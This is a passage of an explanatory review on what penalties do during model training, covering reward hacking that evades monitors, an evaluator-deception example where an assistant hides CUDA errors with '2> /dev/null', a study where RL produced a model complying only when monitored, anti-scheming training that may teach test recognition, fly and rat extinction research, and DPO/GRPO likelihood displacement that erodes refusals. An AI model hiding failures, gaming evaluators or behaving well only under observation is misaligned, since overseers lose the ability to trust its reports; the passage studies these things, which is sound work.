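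*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports this effect in models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The monitors made systematic errors, and models penalised for flagged responses learned to hack in ways the monitors missed. Discarding the flagged responses did not prevent hacking either. GRAFT, an alternative method, keeps the flagged responses in training but confines their weight updates to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete afterwards. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that the deletion can also prevent hacks the monitors cannot detect. This suggests that detected and undetected hacks relied on some of the same learned changes. The experiments used small models and simple monitors.

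One commenter on Byrnes's argument objected that monitors only need to be good enough that the model cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes conceded that capable monitors might keep a model from drifting far towards misbehaviour. He still expects the misbehaviour they miss to teach the model to avoid being caught, and he stressed that his claim is about what the model would do if it were sure of escaping detection. The calculation above supports the commenter on how often the model would cheat, provided that it cannot predict what the monitors will miss.

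The same commenter pointed out that a reward reinforces only a limited stretch of earlier actions, so a plan that pays off much later would not be rewarded in training. Byrnes answered that people make plans spanning far more time than any reward they have experienced covers, citing his ten-year-old's 30-year career plan. He limited this reply to future brain-like systems and made weaker claims about current training with verifiable rewards.

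Trainers could also penalise a model for misbehaving in traps, which are tasks where it appears to be unobserved. Byrnes thinks the model would mainly learn to recognise traps. He compares it to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes and would still leave if the guards were gone.

Byrnes raised a more basic objection in earlier notes, where he argued both sides. Learning by trial and error reinforces whatever usually comes before a reward, even if the link is imperfect. For example, people keep checking their phones although there is often nothing new. If honest work usually comes before reward, training should reinforce honesty too. Byrnes replied that a system that often encounters honesty without reward, or reward without honesty, will learn which of the two matters. The strength of the argument for a particular model therefore depends on how many undetected violations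 its training contains.

Byrnes thinks that rewards based on internal states might avoid the problem. He thinks human social instincts work partly this way, because the brain's reward system responds to some of a person's thoughts as well as their actions. Another commenter replied that a model could learn to fake the internal signature of sincerity, just as it could learn to fool an outside observer. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that his argument also covers some rewards of this kind, such as a reward for curiosity, and that he had yet to explain how it fails for others.

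Two motives can also lead to the same reward. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes a model that researchers gave three mild traits: helpfulness, a habit of following rules as a means to an end, and knowledge of when it was under oversight. They showed it no examples of scheming. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only task quality and compliance with policy, but it could still amplify these traits until the model complied only when monitored. The reward covered only monitored episodes, in which a model that always complies behaves the same as one that complies only when monitored. It therefore favoured neither, and the model's existing traits could determine which it became.

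Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity in models that may be seeking a grader's approval instead of the intended goal. The researchers fine-tune a model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the model's behaviour changes to match the new beliefs, the grader's approval was probably part of its aim.

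Trainers can also try to influence which motive a reward strengthens. In inoculation prompting, they instruct the model to cheat during training, so that cheating counts as following instructions. Puria (2026) warns in *Puria's Shortform* that the method might reinforce reward-seeking anyway and only tie it to features of the training environment.

### When evaluators see only part of the work

Human evaluators can leave the same kind of gap. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF in which the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In its main example, an assistant tries to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads a log of the commands' output. Adding `2> /dev/null` to a command discards its error messages but keeps its normal output. If the assistant does this and CUDA fails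 to install, the log shows only the driver installation.

In the example, the driver is worth +1 and the CUDA error −5, so a failure that the evaluator can see scores −4. An evaluator who finds no mention of CUDA may assume that the assistant never tried to install it, and give +1. Let p be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. If hidden and visible failures are equally bad, a log that omits the error scores 1 − 5p, which is better than −4 for any p below 1. If the evaluator would deduct another 5 points for hiding, the log scores 1 − 10p, which is worse than −4 only when p is above 0.5. Successful installations look the same whether or not the assistant hides errors, so only failures affect the comparison. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the assistant stopped hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted.

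Lang and colleagues then generalise the example. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and let O(s) be what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator forms a belief B about what happened, and the apparent value is

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns G_obs instead of G. The difference between them is the evaluator's overestimation minus the evaluator's underestimation. Writing J for a policy's average true value, J_obs for its average apparent value, and E⁺ and E⁻ for its average over- and underestimation,

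J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

A policy that only looks best has a higher apparent value (J_obs) and a lower true value (J) than the policy that is actually best, so its overestimation minus its underestimation (E⁺ − E⁻) must be larger. It therefore causes more overestimation, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or less underestimation while lowering true value, which they call overjustification, or both.

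A second example illustrates overjustification. The assistant installs NumPy, a numerical library. A successful installation prints nothing by default, so a sceptical evaluator may suspect that the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to print a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to read. Partial observation can therefore select for excessive reporting as well as concealment, depending on what the evaluator assumes when the log shows nothing.

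The proof requires that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes the evaluator calculates an expected value over everything that might have happened, which real people don't do. The argument extends to DPO because preferences based on partial observations lead to the same G_obs.

Training can sometimes correct for what evaluators miss. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which standard RLHF always led to a suboptimal action. Building the evaluator's beliefs into the training led to the best action in three of them. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant hides errors, so the evaluator's comparisons could not determine separate values for the two outcomes.

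### Measuring selection on a trait

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, expects training to select more strongly for hidden misbehaviour as models improve, because people will be able to check a smaller share of what the models do. It argues that monitoring a model's reasoning doesn't avoid the problem, since training against such a monitor can also produce reasoning that conceals misbehaviour.

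Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines. They want to identify the pressures that favour misaligned traits so that developers can change those pressures instead of trying to correct the traits they produce.

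Working separately, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact equation for the change in a trait's average level T during one update:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the response's new probability divided by its old one. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The covariance is positive if responses with the trait gain probability, whether or not the trait caused their reward. The other term measures changes in the trait score of the same response. It is zero if researchers score the trait from the text alone, but can be nonzero if they score it from the model's activations.

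In the first step of the date example, ω is about 1.29 for honest attempts, 0.53 for announced cheating and 2.35 for silent cheating. Total cheating falls by 0.146, because announced cheating falls by 0.214 while silent cheating rises by 0.068. A trainer who measures only total cheating would miss the increase in silent cheating.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Prompts included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When 75 or 90 per cent of the training hints were right, two of three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint in later tests. At 50 per cent, one run in three did. When 10 or 25 per cent of the hints were right, or there were no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect in the tests. The equation's estimates came within 0.016 of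 the measured changes, but the equation cannot predict which runs will turn sycophantic, because it accounts for a change only once both versions of the model exist.

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during training on word problems. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into simpler components. They measured the features at layer 12 and trained only the later layers. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

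The layers that compute those features had not changed. The averages moved only because the model was writing different text. A drop in a feature's average activation therefore does not show that training weakened the computation behind it. To check for that, researchers also need to run the old and new models on identical text.

Soubki and colleagues suggest suppressing an unwanted trait by subtracting a multiple of its score from the reward. This works only as well as the score measures the trait. If cheating is scored by whether the reasoning mentions it, subtracting the score applies the same penalty as in the date example.

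Training against scheming raises the same problem, since a model that gets better at recognising tests may avoid covert actions only during them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a written anti-scheming policy before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to the task, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of tests for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising tests. The rate at which they wrote that they might be in a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. Anti-scheming training is not the only cause of such statements, because the rate also rose, from 2 to 20.6 per cent, in a separate OpenAI run that trained only for capability. The increases for o3 and o4-mini are too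 small to explain the whole drop in covert actions, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

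## How animal brains assign blame and what extinction leaves behind

A rat that stops pressing a lever may have lost the habit or may only be holding it back, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. To look beyond behaviour, neuroscientists can stimulate a single synapse, the junction between two neurons, and measure how a later reward signal affects it. In fruit flies, they can also image the neurons that store a memory after extinction, the fading of a learned response when the expected outcome stops coming.

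### The three-factor rule

Neurons fire within milliseconds, but the results of an action often arrive seconds later. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review a theory of how synapses bridge this gap. The first factor is the activity of the sending neuron, and the second is the state of the receiving neuron. When the two coincide, they leave an eligibility trace at the synapse, a temporary chemical state that doesn't yet alter its strength. The third factor is a later signal about the outcome, such as a burst of dopamine. If it arrives before the trace fades, the synapse changes:

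de/dt = η f(x) g(y) − e/τ

dw/dt = e × M(t)

Here x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, and f and g are functions that depend on the type of neuron. The trace is e, its decay time is τ, the strength of the synapse is w, and the third factor is M. In reward learning, M is the reward minus the expected reward, which has the same form as an advantage. If M is negative, a synapse with a positive trace weakens.

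Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle and succeeds only on the third attempt. Suppose the attempts are one second apart, each leaves a trace of 1 at a different synapse, and a brief reward signal of size 1 arrives one second after the last attempt. The table shows how much each synapse strengthens:

| Decay time of the trace | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
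|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 second | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 10 seconds | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The shortest trace has almost disappeared by the time the reward arrives, while with the longest, the failures get nearly as much credit as the success. Gerstner and colleagues therefore expect traces for simple actions to last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds. If the third attempt had knocked the bottle over and M were −1, each synapse would have weakened by the same numbers.

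An outcome signal can change the right synapses without being sent only to them. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) describes an animal that turns left in a maze and finds food. Dopamine reaches many synapses, but it strengthens only those where neurons representing the junction and neurons representing the left turn were active together.

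### Measuring the traces

In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014), Yagishita and colleagues tested the rule in the striatum, a region that helps select actions. They released the neurotransmitter glutamate onto a single dendritic spine, a tiny synapse-bearing bump on the receiving neuron, and immediately made the neuron fire three times. They repeated this pairing ten times within a second and used light to trigger a dopamine burst at various moments.

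The spine grew only when the dopamine arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the input. Dopamine one second before the pairing began, or five seconds after, had no effect. Larger spines also had stronger synapses.

In *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020) note that pairing without dopamine changed nothing. They propose that the physical basis for the trace is an enzyme called AC1, which becomes active only when a calcium signal from the paired firing overlaps with a dopamine signal. In their model, the calcium's effect begins after about 0.3 seconds and fades over about 2 seconds, which reproduces the measured window. In *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*, Shindou, Shindou and colleagues tested the same hypothesis with electrical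 recordings in mouse striatum and also concluded that dopamine acts on a silent trace.

These results concern strengthening, but He, Huertas and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, looked for traces of both strengthening and weakening in slices of mouse cortex. They stimulated two separate inputs to the same neuron, one 10 milliseconds before a burst in that neuron and the other 10 milliseconds after it. With no added chemical, neither input changed. A ten-second puff of noradrenaline straight after the pairing strengthened only the input that had fired before the burst, while a puff of serotonin weakened only the input that had fired after it.

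The trace for strengthening lasted longer. Delaying the noradrenaline by five seconds roughly halved its effect, and a ten-second delay eliminated it. Serotonin had no effect after a five-second delay. He et al. also used light to make nerve fibres release the brain's own noradrenaline or serotonin, which worked when the release came after the pairing but not before it. An input whose pairings fell ten seconds away from the light pulses did not change, even though another input to the same neuron did.

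In the simple equation, the sign of the third factor determines whether an active synapse strengthens or weakens. In these slices, the order of firing determined the direction and the later chemical only made the change permanent, so serotonin could not weaken every synapse that had just been active. But Gerstner and colleagues describe experiments in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, where a pairing that normally weakens a synapse strengthens it if dopamine arrives up to a minute later.

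### What a negative signal changes

When an expected reward doesn't come, dopamine in the striatum briefly drops. This dip resembles a GRPO penalty, which also occurs when a reward falls below a baseline.

Most neurons in the striatum carry one of two types of dopamine receptor, D1 or D2, and the two populations have broadly opposite effects on action. The dopamine bursts described above strengthened synapses on D1 neurons. *The critical balance between dopamine D2 receptor and RGS* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2021) summarises experiments in which dopamine dips of 0.5 to 2 seconds strengthened synapses on D2 neurons. The dip had to coincide with paired firing, with adenosine also present. Animals need this strengthening to learn which of two similar cues predicts a reward. In these experiments, then, a worse-than-expected outcome strengthened synapses on the opposing population.

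That mechanism doesn't explain every response to a missing reward. Mice that had learned to lick for a reward after a tone used dopamine dips to tell that tone from others, but they did not need the dips or the D2 neurons to stop licking when the rewards stopped. D2 neurons may matter more for voluntary actions. *Local D2- to D1-neuron transmodulation updates goal-directed learning in the striatum* (2020) examines how mice learn to withhold actions that no longer bring a reward, and reports that D2 neurons extensively modify the activity of D1 neurons across the striatum. A penalised response from a language model is closer to a withheld action than to a tone that no longer predicts a reward, though the model has neither type of neuron.

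A synapse might also weaken without any negative signal. Huertas, Schwettmann and Shouval (2016), in *The Role of Multiple Neuromodulators in Reinforcement Learning*, model a synapse with two competing traces:

dw/dt = η (R_p T_p − R_d T_d)

T_p is the trace for strengthening and T_d the trace for weakening, while R_p and R_d are the signals that convert them. In the simulations, T_p decays over 5 seconds and T_d over 1.5 seconds. The model also requires T_d to reach a higher peak. Suppose the peaks are 1.0 and 1.5, and a single reward signal of size 1 converts both traces:

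| Delay before the reward signal | Strengthening trace | Weakening trace | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.90 | 1.07 | −0.17 |
| 0.87 seconds | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 0.40 | +0.27 |

The same reward weakens the synapse after a short delay and strengthens it after a long one. Separate signals for the two traces can also reverse the result. If R_d were twice as strong as R_p, the change at 2 seconds would be −0.12.

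Huertas and colleagues designed the model to explain why learning stops. In many theories, the brain's prediction of a reward eventually cancels the reward signal, much as a GRPO advantage falls to zero when every response in a group scores the same. But networks in visual cortex settled on a stable estimate of the reward's timing even when experimenters delivered the chemical signal directly, which no prediction could cancel. In the model, strengthening the connections makes the network's activity last longer after a stimulus. This shrinks the gap between the end of that activity and the reward until the two traces balance, and learning stops even though the reward still comes.

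The slice experiments support the different decay times, but the higher peak of the weakening trace is an assumption. The model shows only that a synapse can weaken without a punishment signal reaching it.

### A memory that survives extinction

In fruit flies, researchers can see where learning changes the path from a stimulus to an action. Neurons called Kenyon cells respond to odours and connect to output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. When dopamine reaches part of an active Kenyon cell, it usually weakens the cell's connections to the output neurons there. Punishment releases dopamine where Kenyon cells meet approach neurons, and reward releases it where they meet avoidance neurons. After an odour has been paired with a shock, it activates the approach neurons less, and the fly avoids it.

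The main change is therefore in the connections leaving the Kenyon cells, after the fly's brain has recognised the odour. The rule has exceptions. According to *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons*, signals strengthened at some of these synapses and weakened at others, even along the same nerve fibre.

Felsenberg, Jacob and colleagues (2018), in *Integration of Parallel Opposing Memories Underlies Memory Extinction*, trained flies by pairing one odour with 90-volt shocks and presenting another odour without them. Half an hour later, they presented the shocked odour again with no shock. Both two presentations 15 minutes apart and five at one-minute intervals reduced the flies' avoidance of the shocked odour when they later chose between the two. Presenting the other odour instead did not reduce it.

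The missing shock acted on the flies' brains like a reward. Extinction failed when, during the shock-free presentations, the researchers blocked a cluster of dopamine neurons that includes many reward-signalling cells. Blocking neurons that flies need to learn the original punishment made no difference. Extinction also survived when the reward cluster was blocked only during the final choice, so the flies needed those neurons to form the extinction memory but could use it without them.

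Felsenberg and colleagues then measured calcium signals, which rise when neurons are active. After training, MVP2, a neuron that promotes approach, responded less to the odour paired with shock than to the other odour. This difference remained after extinction, but now M6, a neuron that promotes avoidance, also responded less to the shock-paired odour. The odour therefore drove both approach and avoidance less strongly, so the punishment and extinction memories partly cancelled out in the fly's behaviour.

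The circuit suggests how the old memory triggers the learning that opposes it. Punishment weakens the odour's effect on MVP2, which normally inhibits M6, so the odour then produces more output from M6. That output excites dopamine neurons that signal reward. If no shock follows, their dopamine weakens the connection from the odour to M6. Blocking M6 and a related avoidance neuron during the shock-free presentations impaired extinction, as this account predicts.

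The closest animal parallel to a language-model penalty is reward extinction, in which an animal stops approaching something that used to bring a reward. *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* notes that flies need punishment-signalling dopamine neurons to extinguish a reward memory. In the paper's simulated fly brain, extinction adds an opposing memory trace and leaves the original one unaltered. The paper also cites experiments in mice and rats in which reward-related dopamine neurons were needed to extinguish fear, so the principle may extend to mammals.

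An opposing memory cancels another memory at a later stage of the circuit. A gate would instead block the use of an intact memory, and flies may also have something like this. *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* proposes that dopamine forms memories through its effect on Kenyon cells and controls their retrieval through separate synapses on the output neurons. The evidence for its role in forming memories is much stronger.

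### How extinguished responses return

Behavioural experiments pointed to surviving memories long before researchers could image them. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* describes it as widely accepted that extinguishing a response doesn't erase the original trace. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone freezes when the tone sounds. Repeating the tone without the shock reduces the freezing, but it can return in at least four ways. Three of them have a rough counterpart in language models:

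| Effect | What happens in the rat | Closest test in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Freezing returns after a delay | None, because the weights don't change between uses |
| Renewal | Freezing returns outside the box where extinction took place | Prompts unlike those used in the penalty training |
| Reinstatement | Freezing returns after a few shocks without the tone | Further training on related material that omits the penalised response |
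| Rapid reacquisition | New pairings of tone and shock restore freezing faster than the first ones created it | A relearning test |

Spontaneous recovery and renewal are the most direct evidence that the memory survived, because the rat receives no further shocks before the freezing returns. Reinstatement adds shocks but doesn't pair them with the tone. Rapid reacquisition is harder to interpret because it pairs the tone with shocks again, and something other than the old memory, such as greater attention to tones, could speed up the learning.

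Punished actions can return as well. A rat that stops pressing a food lever because each press brings a shock will usually start again once the shocks end. It may also hold back less in a box where it has never been punished.

Behaviour can change without further training if two opposing memories fade at different speeds. *Spaced Training Forms Complementary Long-Term Memories of Opposite Valence in Drosophila* describes flies trained to associate an odour with sugar mixed with a bitter substance. They avoided the odour at first and later approached it, because the memory of the sugar lasted longer. An extinction memory that faded before the original one would produce spontaneous recovery in the same way.

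Felsenberg and colleagues also retrained flies after extinction. Immediately afterwards, the flies avoided the odour as strongly as flies that had not gone through extinction. Ninety minutes later, they avoided it more than flies that had been trained only once. If extinction had erased the first memory, retraining should have had about the same effect as a single round of training.

Extinction could still erase part of the memory. Felsenberg and colleagues compared each fly's responses to the two odours, and the difference in MVP2's responses could have shrunk during extinction while remaining large enough to detect. Fly synapses can also change in the opposite direction. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* notes that flies learn to approach an odour that follows a shock, apparently because it predicts relief, and describes a second signalling pathway thought to strengthen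 the synapses that ordinary punishment weakens. Such a pathway could reverse at least part of a memory at the synapses that store it.

In mammals, whether extinguished fear returns seems to depend on age. In rats less than about three weeks old, it usually does not return in the ways adult fear does. In adults, a single reminder shortly before extinction has prevented the return of fear in some experiments, but other laboratories have failed to reproduce the effect. Even when fear does not return, a trace could remain that is too weak to cause freezing but strong enough to speed up relearning.

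### Comparing brains with gradient training

The update for a weight in a language model looks much like the three-factor rule:

ΔW_ij = η × A × d_i × x_j

Here x_j is the activity of the sending unit, A is the advantage, and d_i is how much the response's log-probability would rise if the output of unit i rose slightly. Gerstner and colleagues classify rules derived from Williams's work as three-factor rules. GRPO broadcasts a single advantage just as the brain broadcasts dopamine, but the two kinds of learning differ in d_i.

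Backpropagation gives every unit its own d_i, whereas a synapse that follows the basic three-factor rule has only its own trace and the broadcast signal. In the earlier toy network, backpropagation did not change the weights behind the date-library unit, because that unit had no influence on the penalised token. A three-factor rule with a negative signal would have weakened those weights, because the neurons on both sides of each synapse had just been active together. Over many trials, irrelevant activity would come before good outcomes as often as before bad ones, so most of this misplaced blame would cancel out. Gradient training avoids the error within a single response.

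Brains may have more precise feedback than a single broadcast signal. Fly dopamine neurons serve separate areas, so reward and punishment can change different connections. Gerstner and colleagues note that exact backpropagation would need a finely tuned feedback circuit, but that artificial networks can also learn from feedback sent through fixed random connections. It is unknown whether real brains use anything similar.

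A second difference is that a decaying trace assigns more blame to recent actions. With a one-second decay, the synapse for the baby's third attempt changes about seven times as much as the one for the first, whereas GRPO would penalize all three attempts equally. Like discounting, a decaying trace helps only when the mistake came shortly before the outcome. A trace that fades within seconds cannot connect an action to a much later result on its own, so animals need another process, such as learned predictions of reward, for longer delays.

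Extinction in flies and penalties in language models also differ in where they make changes. Fly extinction can leave the punishment trace in place because different dopamine neurons act on different connections. A language model has no connections reserved for learning that an old response is no longer rewarded, so a penalty can also change weights the model uses for honest work. A penalty can still produce something similar to the fly's opposing memory. In the toy network, for example, it turned a weak link negative and barely changed the computation behind it.

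The fly result is therefore more useful for suggesting what to measure in a language model than for predicting what the measurement will show. If a penalty has added an opposing influence, the internal signal for the old behaviour should still appear on identical text, and removing the opposing component should restore the behaviour. Neither would happen if the penalty had weakened the original computation instead. Renewal is a reason to test a penalised model on prompts very different from its training data, and reinstatement is a reason to test it again after seemingly unrelated fine-tuning. These tests make sense whether or not a language model resembles a brain.

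Other parallels are only suggestive. Dopamine and the advantage both reflect the difference between an outcome and an expectation, but this similarity doesn't show where the resulting change will occur. The decay times of biological traces don't translate naturally into tokens, and GRPO and DPO have nothing that corresponds to the separate roles of noradrenaline and serotonin.

### Whether a low score attaches a negative value

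The philosophy paper *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) argues that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. It distinguishes association from inference by what can change a step from one thought to another. An inference should respond to reasons, while an association responds only to extinction or counterconditioning. Counterconditioning links something already familiar to an opposite value, as when a dog that likes to leave the yard gets a shock at the boundary.

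Gottlieb and colleagues classify further pre-training as extinction and RLHF as counterconditioning. They imagine a model that tells users "that's a stupid question" until low ratings make it stop. In their view, the low ratings plausibly attach a negative valence to the existing association and so discourage the step that leads to the insult. They define valence by its function, mainly to encourage or discourage behaviour, and don't claim that the model feels anything.

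On that definition, the claim fits any penalty that works, but it reveals little about what happened inside the network. Training could make the insult rarer by weakening the association, blocking its route to the output or damaging the model's ability to judge questions, and all three would count as negative valence. A response can also become rarer without receiving a low score. In the earlier example with four continuations, penalising gibberish reduced the probability of the honest fix.

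The comparison with extinction has a similar problem. Gottlieb and colleagues describe extinction as weakening an association, but the punishment trace in flies remained after extinction. Even if further pre-training is a form of extinction, it may leave the old association in place.

Another objection to Gottlieb and colleagues' wider argument is that a gradient update can alter any computation that affects the output, including one that follows a rule, so the success of penalties doesn't show that the penalised step was associative. They would answer that a real inference should also respond to reasons. They doubt that a prompt can supply a reason in the required sense, because it leaves the weights unchanged, and they think a model's standing beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights. Their answer relies on this view of belief, which is disputed because a prompt can change what a model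 concludes for the rest of a conversation.

A stronger version of the valence claim, which would be easier to test, is that the association survives and the network also stores a negative value for it. If so, the model's activations should still represent the insult, along with a signal that it is a bad option, and that signal should discourage rewordings that no evaluator ever penalised. Nothing in the training rule requires this. The update keeps no separate record of the score, and PPO uses its value estimates only in training. A penalised response isn't necessarily one the evaluator disliked, since a good score below the baseline also leads to a penalty. A model might still learn to represent which responses tend to score badly. To show that it had, researchers would need to find that signal in the activations and check whether removing it brought the insult back.

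## Where probability goes when a response is penalised

A language model's output probabilities add up to 1, so any probability a penalised response loses goes to other responses. Researchers can track this by saving copies of the model during training and computing the probability each copy assigns to a fixed set of responses. Where the probability goes depends mainly on how likely the penalised response was initially and how closely it resembles the responses the trainers want to keep.

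### Squeezing

In the earlier example with four continuations, penalising the gibberish made the most likely continuation, special-casing the tests, even more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. It compounds over repeated updates. If trainers penalise the gibberish several times in a row and reward nothing, the probabilities become:

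| Continuation | Start | 1 update | 3 updates | 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-case the tests | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Fix the bug | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Ask for help | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Gibberish | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | below 0.0001 |

The gibberish response had a probability of only 0.02, so penalising it could free no more than that. Nearly all the probability that cheating gained came from the honest fix and the request for help, neither of which had been penalised.

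DPO can easily create these conditions, because its rejected answers don't have to be the model's own. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* uses squeezing to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) examines the effect in models that write code, tracking the average log-probability of several kinds of response on 500 of its 2,500 training examples. According to the paper, the lost probability moves to whichever output the model was most confident in before the update.

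*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, traces the problem to "easy negatives", meaning rejected answers that the model already finds unlikely. DPO's weighting often does too little to shrink their gradients, because the weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, even if the rejected answer has a probability of one in a million.

### When the preferred answer loses probability too

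In the simplest case, DPO should always make the preferred answer more likely. If both answers are single tokens with independent logits, the update raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected one by the same amount and leaves the others alone. In a real model the logits are not independent. Each one is the inner product of the hidden embedding h, the network's final activations for the text so far, and an unembedding W_i, a list of numbers that represents token i:

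z_i = W_i · h

A change in h therefore changes every logit. DPO moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected, which changes token i's logit in proportion to W_i · (W_chosen − W_rejected).

Suppose trainers prefer "No" to "Never", and each unembedding has two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. A step of size 1 along the direction (1, −1) has this effect:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
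|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 1) | −3 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The loss falls because "No" is now further ahead of "Never", but "No" has lost a third of its probability and "Yes" is five times as likely. This happens because the two negative answers have so much in common that the difference between them points partly towards agreement.

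Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same pattern in real models and called it likelihood displacement. They fine-tuned each model to give the preferred token when asked whether it agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When "No" was preferred to "Never", OLMo-1B's probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When "Sure" was preferred to "Yes", Llama-3-8B's probability for "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" gained. Some displacement was harmless. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained notably were variants of the same word, such as lower-case "yes".

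For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. If H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings across the preferred response and H⁻ the sum across the rejected one, then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

The derivation makes a large simplification by treating the hidden embeddings as numbers that training can set freely, but the score worked well in practice. On subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, the preferred responses' log-probability fell more when the score was higher. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

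Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts, sampled two responses to each prompt, and ran DPO with refusals preferred. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the update penalised one refusal in favour of another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8, although the training was meant only to teach refusal. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

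This is collateral suppression at the level of outputs. A trainer who ranked two honest date functions by style could similarly make both less likely and special-casing more likely. But DPO has often improved general instruction following, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

### Correct answers under GRPO

GRPO penalises responses the model has just written, so it seldom penalises very unlikely ones, but the wrong responses can still resemble the right ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects correct responses in three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight responses to each maths question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they applied one GRPO update and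 recorded how the log-probability of the correct responses changed. They reset the model before each question so that each result reflected only one update.

Some correct responses barely gained probability, and in one of the models many lost it, a problem the researchers call lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties and kept the rewards, many of the worst-affected responses gained several times as much. However, some correct responses in the maths-trained Qwen model gained more with the penalties than without them.

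When training lowers a token's logit at one position, it also lowers that logit at positions with similar hidden embeddings. This happens because the update changes the token's unembedding in proportion to the hidden embedding at the first position, which shifts the token's logit at every other position in proportion to the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. For example, if a penalty subtracts 0.4 times the embedding (1, 1) from the unembedding of "prime", the logit of "prime" falls by 0.8 at that position and by 0.72 at a position in a correct response with the embedding (1, 0.8). At a position with the embedding (1, −1), it would not change.

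The questions with the smallest gains had wrong responses that were nearly right, or that gave the right answer in the wrong format. One question asked how many odd primes there are below 30. A wrong response listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. The penalised tokens that did most to hold down the probability of correct responses included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which were part of correct reasoning steps.

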